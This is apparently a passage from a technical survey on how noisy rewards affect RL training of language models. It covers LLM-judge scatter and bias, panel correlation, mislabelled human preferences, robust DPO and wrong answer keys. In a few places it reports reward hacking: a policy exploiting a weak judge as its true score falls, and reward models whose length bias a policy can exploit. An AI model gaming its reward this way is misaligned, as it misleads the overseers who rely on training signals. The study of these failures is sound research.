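Much of the variation between repeated scores comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable word. Sunkavalli used 0.7 and found that this choice caused between 38 and 100 percent of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

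A judge's consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of items from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. Two of the judges rated the coherence of summaries consistently but their fluency very inconsistently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a small Qwen3 judge's verdicts were on pairs of answers. The instability was about three times as high on hard pairs as on easy ones. It barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, so random sampling was probably not the main cause.

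Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the scatter in a judge's scores, but can turn it into bias. Suppose a judge uses a 1–5 scale and would give one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. For a slightly better answer, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0, both answers always get a 4, so the difference between them is lost. Coarse scales make this rounding worse. Sampling one score for each answer keeps the difference on average, but ranks the worse answer higher 12 percent of the time. Computing expected scores from the probabilities gives 3.6 and 3.8, with no scatter or rounding. These expected scores equal the average of infinitely many sampled scores, so they still contain the judge's systematic errors.

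### Scatter inside a GRPO group

The judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human scores to 189 below them. This hardly matters for GRPO if the same judge scores the whole group, because subtracting the group average removes a constant offset. If a training system sends a group's eight answers to different judges, the judges' differences in severity add scatter to the scores.

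What matters is the size of the scatter compared with the real differences between the answers. Suppose two answers differ in quality by Δ, the scatter is normal with standard deviation s, and the judge scores each answer k times. The average scores put the two in the right order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If Δ equals s, the order is right 76 percent of the time with one score each and 92 percent with four. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the formula for a cheaper scheme, which compares a single score of one answer with the average of n scores of the other. With n = 4 this gets the order right 81 percent of the time, and no n can raise it above 84 percent.

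Bias changes the average gap between two answers' scores. If the better answer leads by 0.1 but the judge's bias favours the worse one by 0.15, the average gap becomes −0.05. With a scatter of 0.1 in each score, scoring each answer once ranks them correctly 36 percent of the time, and averaging 16 scores per answer lowers that to 8 percent.

The scores of the students' essays on the same prompt had a standard deviation of 117 points, well above the 43 points of scatter. Eight answers that one model writes to the same prompt are probably much more alike, so their ranking would depend more on luck.

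### What a panel of judges is worth

Averaging several different judges can reduce the bias that belongs to each, provided they make different mistakes. If n judges' errors each have variance v and any two of them have correlation c, their average has error variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The same panel of independent judges would have v/n. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

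independent judges, and however many judges join, this number cannot exceed 1/c. Xin's measurement of errors within a group of answers relied on the same formula.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models from seven developers is equivalent to. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two replies, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44. The panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most about 2.3. Averaging nine such judges halves the error variance of one, and averaging a thousand would still leave 44 percent of it. On three tests of whether one statement follows from others or best explains them, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges.

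The errors of two judges from the same developer were only slightly more similar than those of two judges from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. On one test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 percent of them.

The best single judge outperformed the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four tests and did about as well on the fourth. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. But picking the best judge requires correct labels, and without them, using a panel still avoids the risk of picking the worst judge. Some of the shared error may also reflect disagreement among people, since on three of the tests Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human annotators as a mistake. But on one of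 these tests, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

The formula also covers repeated scores from one judge, because they share that judge's bias. In the essay data, the judge's reaction to an essay makes up 65 percent of the error that GRPO cannot cancel, so c is 0.65. Four scores from one judge are equivalent to about 1.4 independent scores. Four different judges with Kohli's correlation of 0.44 give the equivalent of 1.7 for the same number of calls. The essay data alone would give a higher figure for different judges, but only because an error shared by all twelve judges appears in those data as a real difference between essays.

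### Training with model judges

In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once with a 30-billion-parameter judge and once with a 4-billion-parameter judge, then scored its programs by running the tests. The untrained model scored 48.7, and training on clean rewards reached a best score of 90.0. The run with the larger judge reached a best score of 87.1 and ended at 86.9, while the run with the smaller judge reached 70.4 and fell to 65.2 by the end.

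The model trained with the small judge scored far below the 80.6 that the same model reached late in training with 40 percent of its groups flipped. The small judge passed over 90 percent of the correct test results, but it also accepted more wrong ones than the large judge. Its reward kept rising while the true score fell, which is typical of a model exploiting its judge, although these runs are not enough to establish that. The two judges differ in the number and kind of their errors, so a single run with each is not enough to tell which difference caused the gap.

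Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared judges that see a reference answer. They measured each judge's accuracy on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and used four of the judges as GRPO rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. The two judges with accuracies of 92.0 and 94.8 percent produced clear gains. The other two scored 61.0 and 81.1 percent, and the paper reports that training with these weaker judges could leave the model worse than before.

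Because half the answers were right, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.22 and 0.62 for the two weaker judges. If their errors had been random, the model should have learned more slowly but still improved. Its decline suggests that the errors depended on what the answer said, or that J fell during training. Yan and colleagues also attribute the decline to biased rewards. The evidence is a set of training curves with no repeated runs reported, so the accuracy at which a judge becomes useful could be anywhere between 81 and 92 percent, or could vary by task.

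Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, eliminated scatter by computing the reward from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked, without a reference, whether an answer was correct. Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, in 12 pairings of model and judge. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, and most judges approved a growing share of the answers. With the true labels as reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one gained too little for a useful comparison. With the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 as its judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 percent to 2 percent in 150 steps. Before training, this judge had scored a right answer above a wrong one about 76 percent of the time.

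In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the version of Qwen3-4B without later tuning, on medical questions, with two judges scoring each answer against a rubric. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Some runs used the judges' token probabilities to give more weight to the more confident judge. Others dropped any answer whose two scores differed by more than 30 percent of the scale, giving it the group's average reward so that its advantage was zero.

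| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, token probabilities | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, token probabilities, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average scored between its two judges, much as Kohli's panels failed to beat their best member. There is only weak evidence that dropping answers on which the judges disagree helps. In a test of different thresholds, dropping 2 percent of answers lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while dropping 5 percent raised it to 0.330. This jump seems most likely to come from differences between training runs, which the HealthBench confidence intervals leave out because they cover only the choice of questions.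 Liu and colleagues also picked the threshold using 1,000 of the test questions. On graduate-level science questions, they trained five times per setting and picked the threshold on separate questions. There, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, not a significant difference.

### More scores or more answers

Yan and colleagues note that a judge that writes out its reasoning costs about as much to run as the model it is judging. A fixed budget can therefore pay for either several scores per answer or more answers with one score each.

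Let an answer cost g and a judge call h, and let V be the average squared advantage without scatter. For a plain policy gradient, the variance at a fixed budget is roughly proportional to

$$\left(V + \frac{s^2}{k}\right)(g + kh)$$

A second score per answer lowers this only if g/h is greater than 2V/s². If answers and judge calls cost the same, the scatter's variance has to be more than twice V. With the variances in the essay data, an answer would have to cost 18 times as much to write as to judge. The threshold should be lower for a model whose answers are all alike. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the formula leaves out, and this gives scatter more weight in groups of similar answers. Even so, scoring more answers once each is the better default. When a second call is worthwhile, it should usually go to a different judge, because that also reduces the effect of the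 first judge's individual bias.

Extra judge calls can also be used to compare answers. A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot take the others into account when scoring it, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) found separate scoring less effective for long open-ended writing. Comparing every pair of answers took 28 calls per prompt, while a tournament took 21, cut training from 89 hours to 68 and scored 6 points higher.

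A reference answer can remove some of the bias that all the judges share, which collecting more scores or more answers will not remove. On Yan and colleagues' test, the small judge Qwen3-4B was right 92.0 percent of the time with a reference answer, while Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, was right 78.9 percent of the time without one.

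## Mislabelled human preferences

In RLHF, people's mistakes reach the language model only through the reward model fitted to their comparisons, which changes the effect of those mistakes.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. A person who sees answers A and B prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

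where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 4 gives 98 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers ranked four to nine replies at a time, and each ranking supplied a comparison for every pair.

The formula assumes that people will disagree about close pairs. This disagreement is necessary for estimating how much better A is, because the only evidence is the share of people who choose A. A dissenting vote is therefore not necessarily mislabelled.

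### How often people disagree

The agreement rate of 72.6 percent in that project is typical. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70 percent of judgements about helpfulness and 86 percent about harmlessness, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of only about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. When their first preference had been only slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases.

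The rate at which two labellers agree isn't enough to determine how many labels are wrong. If each labeller independently reverses a shared true preference with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Under this model, 72.6 percent agreement implies that 16 percent of labels are wrong, and 63 percent implies about a quarter. But the Bradley–Terry formula also gives 72.6 percent agreement, with no mistakes, if the true reward gap in every pair is 1.6.

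### What random flips do to the gaps

Suppose that labels flip at random with probability e. The chance of seeing A preferred becomes

$$\tilde P = e + (1-2e)\,P$$

and a reward model that ignores the flips learns the gap that corresponds to P̃. (The factor 1 − 2e is J for flips that are equally likely in both directions.) With unlimited data, it learns these gaps:

| True gap | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 |
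|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Mislabelling preserves the order of the answers' rewards but shrinks large gaps the most. At e = 0.2, the reward model penalizes an answer 4 points worse than the best one only a third more than an answer 2 points worse. It therefore penalizes the worst answers too little.

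The reward model is sure to keep the true order only for answers that people compared directly. Suppose A's true reward is 4.5 higher than C's, while B's is 2 higher than M's, which is 2 higher than C's. A is then better than B by 0.5. If the data contain only these three comparisons and e is 0.2, the reward model scores A 1.35 above C and B 1.97 above C, so it ranks B above A. Indirect comparisons are common, because people compare answers to some prompts and the reward model then scores answers to others.

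If the answers are placed in random positions, label flips that depend on position are no worse than symmetric flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that different flip rates in the two directions are then equivalent to a single symmetric rate. For example, a labeller who errs 30 percent of the time when the better answer is on the right and 10 percent when it is on the left has the same effect as one who errs 20 percent of the time in both cases.

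### Errors that outlast the fitting

In RLHF, preference labels are flipped before the policy trains, and fitting the reward model averages over these flips. Any remaining error persists because the reward model makes the same mistake about every similar answer. Only more or better comparisons reduce this error, so sampling more answers doesn't help.

For example, suppose that people slightly prefer prose to bullet points, with a true gap of 0.2, and that the data includes 50 relevant comparisons. Bullet points win the majority by chance about 24 percent of the time with clean labels and 34 percent of the time with a fifth of the labels flipped. If that happens, training pushes the policy towards bullet points on every prompt for as long as it runs. With 5,000 comparisons, the risk is negligible even with the flips.

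The remaining error can also have a pattern, even when the labels were flipped at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. In the smaller of two models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent flipped. As the labels became less informative about quality, the scores depended more on length, which a policy can easily exploit.

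New comparisons during training can correct such errors where they matter, on the answers that the policy has begun to produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also tried fitting the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. Their Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

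### Experiments with flipped labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the standard early measurement of how mislabelled preferences affect training. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers corrupted 5 to 50 percent of them. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on the corrupted preferences and measured its win rate, or how often its outputs beat those of the starting model. Below 30 percent noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 percent noise but made it worse at 50 percent.

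The steep drop fits the formula. For small gaps, the number of comparisons needed for a given reliability grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², so it is 2.8 times the clean number at e = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. A dataset of fixed size can therefore be adequate at one value of e and far too small at a somewhat higher one.

Reward models show the same tolerance to moderate rates of label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench accuracy of 84.3 percent with clean labels, 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, and 75.7 percent with half replaced. Replacing half the labels with random ones is roughly equivalent to flipping a quarter of them.

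Accuracy doesn't reflect much of the damage, however, because it depends only on which of two answers scores higher. In Wu's experiments, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at 16 percent flipped labels in an 86-million-parameter model and at 33 percent in a 2-billion-parameter one. The formula predicts halving at 25 percent for small gaps and earlier for large ones, so the larger model's gap shrank less than predicted, for reasons the experiment doesn't establish.

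Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The picks were judged by the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with human preferences. The improvement over a random pick shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50 percent. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50 percent wrong labels, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

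### Finding and correcting the wrong labels

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels by training ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons and averaging the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For about 25 percent of pairs, the average favoured the rejected answer. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16 percent of the 500 validation pairs with the most negative averages, against 96 percent of the 500 with the most positive. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, but reversing those labels made it useful. PPO was more stable with reward models trained on cleaned labels, and GPT-4 rated the resulting replies clearly less harmful but only slightly more helpful.

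Filtering out mislabelled pairs works only if they differ detectably from the rest. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs with small gaps in true preference score, which helped when the noise fell mainly on those pairs, even though it removed over half the data. It did not help with uniform random flips, which are equally common among pairs with large and small gaps. The filter also used the true scores, which nobody has in practice.

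Another option is to keep every pair and account for labelling mistakes in the loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however obvious the choice. This is equivalent to a flip rate of 5 percent. The reward model then fits P̃, rather than P, to the labels, which undoes the shrinkage if the rate is right. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as error-free ones on most of their simulated robot tasks, but they didn't test the assumption separately.

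Most later work of this kind concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO is not a policy-gradient method, since it learns from a fixed set of answers, but it uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a score computed from the model's own probabilities. It scales the update from each pair by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. If the model gives the right order a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a flipped one, so the labels most likely to be wrong have the most influence on training.

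*Robust DPO*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out for a known flip rate ε, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where y_w is the answer labelled better and y_l the other. This is the surrogate-reward correction applied to a loss, and its average over the flips is the clean loss. At ε = 0.2 it adds a third to the push on every pair, flipped ones included, so it relies on having enough data for the errors to cancel.

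*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2017 approach but estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is and the gap in their scores. With a flip probability of 0.2, the method cuts the two pushes in the example from 0.9 to 0.21 and from 0.1 to 0.07. However, it also discounts a correct label whenever the model is confidently wrong.

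*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that finding every flip from one label per pair requires reward gaps of the order of log n, where n is the number of comparisons. This is because an honest labeller picks the worse of two answers with probability of about e^(−Δ) when the gap is Δ. Among 10,000 pairs, fewer than one such honest choice is expected only if the gaps exceed 9.2. At smaller gaps, a label favouring the worse answer could be either a flip or an honest choice. The paper's method, which gives doubtful pairs less weight, kept its win rate as flips rose from 10 to 30 percent and beat ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Removing injected flips can't explain the win over DPO, so the method presumably also gave less weight to labels that were already doubtful in the original data.

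### Errors that depend on the content

People don't err at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what this does to RIME, a method built for random flips. RIME distrusts labels that contradict the reward model's predictions, and reverses some of them. The experiments used simulated robots and reversed the same share of labels in each condition, but chose the pairs differently. With 30 percent of labels wrong, the average returns over five runs were:

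| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with very different motor forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scored closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and close scores together | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Every kind of content-dependent error did more harm than random flips on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but none did on Walker. Standard deviations of 50 to 230 make single comparisons unreliable, but with 40 percent of labels wrong, the HalfCheetah return was 2 when the errors fell on the pairs with the closest scores and 309 when they were random flips. RIME can't detect a wrong label where the reward model has no firm prediction, because the label doesn't stand out. Methods with no defence against noise often did better than RIME, which was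 the best of four methods in only 6 percent of the HalfCheetah cases.

Wu found the same pattern in text. Reversing the preference labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

But mistakes on similar pairs can be harmless. When Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model label images from CartPole, it was wrong 46 percent of the time, yet the agent still learned the task, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the wrong choice does little harm. The two results are compatible because a pair that the reward model can't yet tell apart may actually differ a great deal, and errors on such pairs stop it from learning the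 difference.

### Disagreement that is not error

All of these corrections assume that there is one right label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found real disagreement in 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. In a sample they read to find the causes, over 75 percent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, style or a vague prompt, while errors in the replies contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other.

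If the disagreement between labellers is genuine, a noise correction can make things worse. Suppose 75 percent of users prefer short answers. A reward model fitted to all the votes learns a reward gap of 1.1, which matches the split. A correction that assumes 20 percent of labels were flipped treats most of the minority as mistaken and raises the gap to 2.4. Taking the majority vote before training erases the minority entirely. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models produced about as large a gap on pairs that divided labellers as on pairs they agreed on, even when the models were trained on every vote.

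Fitting the split correctly doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy maximises the score. If 60 percent of people prefer short answers, the gap between the scores of short and long answers is only 0.41. But under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted at 0.1, a policy that began by writing short answers half the time ends up writing them 98 percent of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models to predict a spread as well as a mean, which at least records where people differ.

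Differences in values can't fully explain this disagreement, because people also disagree with themselves. The participants who repeated their choices after three days mostly matched their earlier choices no more often than two different contractors match each other. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer instructions raised unanimous agreement among three annotators on whether an answer was correct from 61 to 75 percent. Wu secretly swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one 200 times. The 50 participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps and often justified a choice they had not made. Many of these preferences seem too weak to count as values.

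The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* seem to have more uniform preferences. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers in the training set. But some of that uniformity came from hiring, because agreement with OpenAI's own researchers was one of four criteria for choosing the labellers, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out. This made people with different preferences less likely to be chosen.

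## Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key gives the wrong reward every time its question comes up but, unlike a bias in a reward model, affects only that question. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human-graded mathematical solutions.

### The reward on a mislabelled question

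A checker with a wrong key rejects every right answer, so its false negative rate on that question is 1. J then equals minus the false positive rate, so it can never be positive. How negative it is depends on how many of the model's wrong answers match the key. Take the eight answers to the dice question, and suppose the checker treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal:

| Answer key | Answers rewarded | Wrong rewards | J on this question |
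|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (correct) | 3 | 0 of 8 | 1 |
| 6/11 | 3 | 6 of 8 | −0.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4 of 8 | −0.2 |
| 7/12 | 0 | 3 of 8 | 0 |

A high average J can hide such questions. If 5 percent of a dataset's keys are as bad as "6/11" and the rest are correct, J averages 0.92 over all questions. Random flips with a J of 0.92 would slightly shrink the average update on every question without reversing it on any. The wrong keys don't affect the other 95 percent of questions, but they push the model the wrong way on their 5 percent every time it trains on them.

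Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces that answer and inactive if it never does. The key "6/11" is active. The key "7/12" is inactive, because all eight answers get a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update. Inactive keys can still reduce the gains from training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions after replacing some keys with text that the model was unlikely to write. Training raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.8 percent to 44.5 percent with a tenth of the keys replaced, but only to 36.1 percent with half replaced. Groups in which every answer gets 0 make each update noisier, but the loss is surprisingly large for keys that produce no updates themselves.

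Right keys on other questions can partly make up for wrong ones, because all questions share the model's parameters. Early in training, accuracy on the mislabelled questions rose along with the rest, and only later fell behind. Yang and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the right answers keep gaining on the wrong keys as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

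where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much learning on one question carries over to another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The proof assumes that the model starts out giving the right answer more often than the wrong key's answer.

### Training on verified wrong labels

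Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage from wrong labels using labels they had checked. They started from a dataset made for the earlier experiments on random rewards. Its labels were supposedly wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, models trained on those labels had scored within 5 points of models trained on clean ones.

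Some of the "wrong" labels were right, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each question. They then compared the labels with these lists, using algebra software and a GPT-5 judge, and removed the 16.4 percent that matched, which left 12,769 questions. The clean-up may have missed some correct labels. An initial hand check of 20 labels had found 8 that were right, and if the true share were 16.4 percent, a sample that size would contain 8 or more only about once in a hundred times.

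Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO for three passes through the questions. With every label wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels. On competition problems, it scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. The average drop across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 percent.

The wrong labels seem to have taught the model little about mathematics. A model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box scored 1.2 to 5.6 points higher than the one trained on wrong labels. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each got one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each got several.

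Average reward during training was about 2.5 times as high with the wrong labels as with the right ones. The wrong labels were the model's own earlier answers, so it already tended to produce them. Zhu and Kang describe the result as a confirmation-bias loop, in which training rewards the model for its existing errors and reduces its incentive to explore.

Random integers between 1 and 1,000 were even worse as labels. After two passes, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. The model should rarely match a random integer, so the distinction between active and inactive keys would predict wasted questions rather than lower scores. A likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A single lucky match among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9, however bad its reasoning, so training reinforces whatever led to the guess.

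Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, supplied with the true error rate. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. A correction that uses a single error rate for all questions cannot restore the right direction on the mislabelled ones.

Errors made by people were harmful too. The BIRD dataset pairs questions about databases with SQL queries as answer keys. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 examples and corrected 372 (62 percent). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Training on the original keys lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set whose own errors had been fixed. With the forward correction, the models were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. These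 losses are moderate for a dataset with 62 percent wrong keys, probably because the models seldom made the same mistakes as the human annotators.

### Models that tolerated wrong keys

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had more encouraging results with a similar kind of label. For each question they mislabeled, they sampled 96 answers from the untrained model and used its most common wrong answer as the key. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 2,048 questions about mathematics, science or graphs.

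When up to 30 percent of the answer keys were wrong, most combinations of model and subject scored about as well as with clean rewards. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong keys. The Llama models got worse at 50 percent and above, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same whatever the share of wrong keys, so it learned the wrong keys about as easily as the right ones.

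Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reasoning faithfulness before reinforcement learning. To measure this, they had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion, even if the conclusion was wrong. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers had supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. A model that can earn rewards without such reasoning can memorise any answer to a question, including a wrong one from the answer key. The models' learning speeds fit this account. With only eight mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B neared its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved far more on new problems.

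The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The judge scored answers to only eight questions at a time. In science, nearly all the models' answers had supporting reasoning. On graph puzzles, the models had similar shares of supported answers but differed in how varied their well-supported answers were.

To test the explanation, Rahman and colleagues tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They gave some copies of the base model extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final solutions. When 70 percent of the answer keys were wrong, the model that got both the extra text and the full reasoning improved the most, and its reasoning supported its answers most often.

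They conclude that fine-tuning on full reasoning is necessary and that the extra text amplifies its effect. Their results with wrong keys support this only in part. Full reasoning without the extra text gave no meaningful improvement, while the extra text with only the final solutions gave a modest one. The claim that full reasoning is necessary rests mainly on their two other tests, which used very few questions or labels chosen by vote.

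### Whether the two results conflict

Plesner and colleagues and Lv and colleagues found training more tolerant of wrong rewards than Zhu and Kang did. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the first two groups having flipped rewards at random. This does not explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes as answer keys.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as robust. Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of training on clean labels, while Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether it still improves. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from eight correctly labelled questions, so it could lose 5 points to wrong keys and still keep most of its gain. Rahman and colleagues plot their results as curves, on which the 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found at 10 percent noise would be hard to see. They also did not compare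 against rewarding format alone, so the remaining correct keys may have contributed little to the gains that Qwen kept.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the untrained model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, spread evenly over that range, so it was right about half the time on average. Zhu and Kang used questions that the model had answered wrongly and took its wrong answers as the labels. The training rewards show the effect of this choice. In Zhu and Kang's runs, wrong labels raised the average reward, so they were easier for the model to produce than the right answers. In the Qwen runs by Rahman and colleagues, more wrong labels lowered the reward, so the wrong answers were harder to produce.

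This is the starting condition in Yang and colleagues' proof. It seems to hold for the Qwen models that tolerated wrong keys and to fail for Zhu and Kang's model. By the same proof, tolerating 70 percent wrong keys requires γG_c to be at least 2.3 times G_n, which is more plausible when the wrong answers are rare. Sorting the questions by how often the untrained model gave the wrong key's answer would test this explanation directly, but neither paper did so.

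Training settings may also have contributed. Rahman and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth of Zhu and Kang's and, unlike them, a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. But Rahman and colleagues also made about 15 passes through the questions instead of three, which gives a model more chances to memorise wrong keys.

### Labels chosen by majority vote

When no answer key exists, training can use the model's most common answer instead. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most frequent one as the key and trained on 32 of the answers with GRPO. In the dice example, a vote that compares answers as strings would pick "6/11", with three votes to two for "1/2" and one for "0.5".

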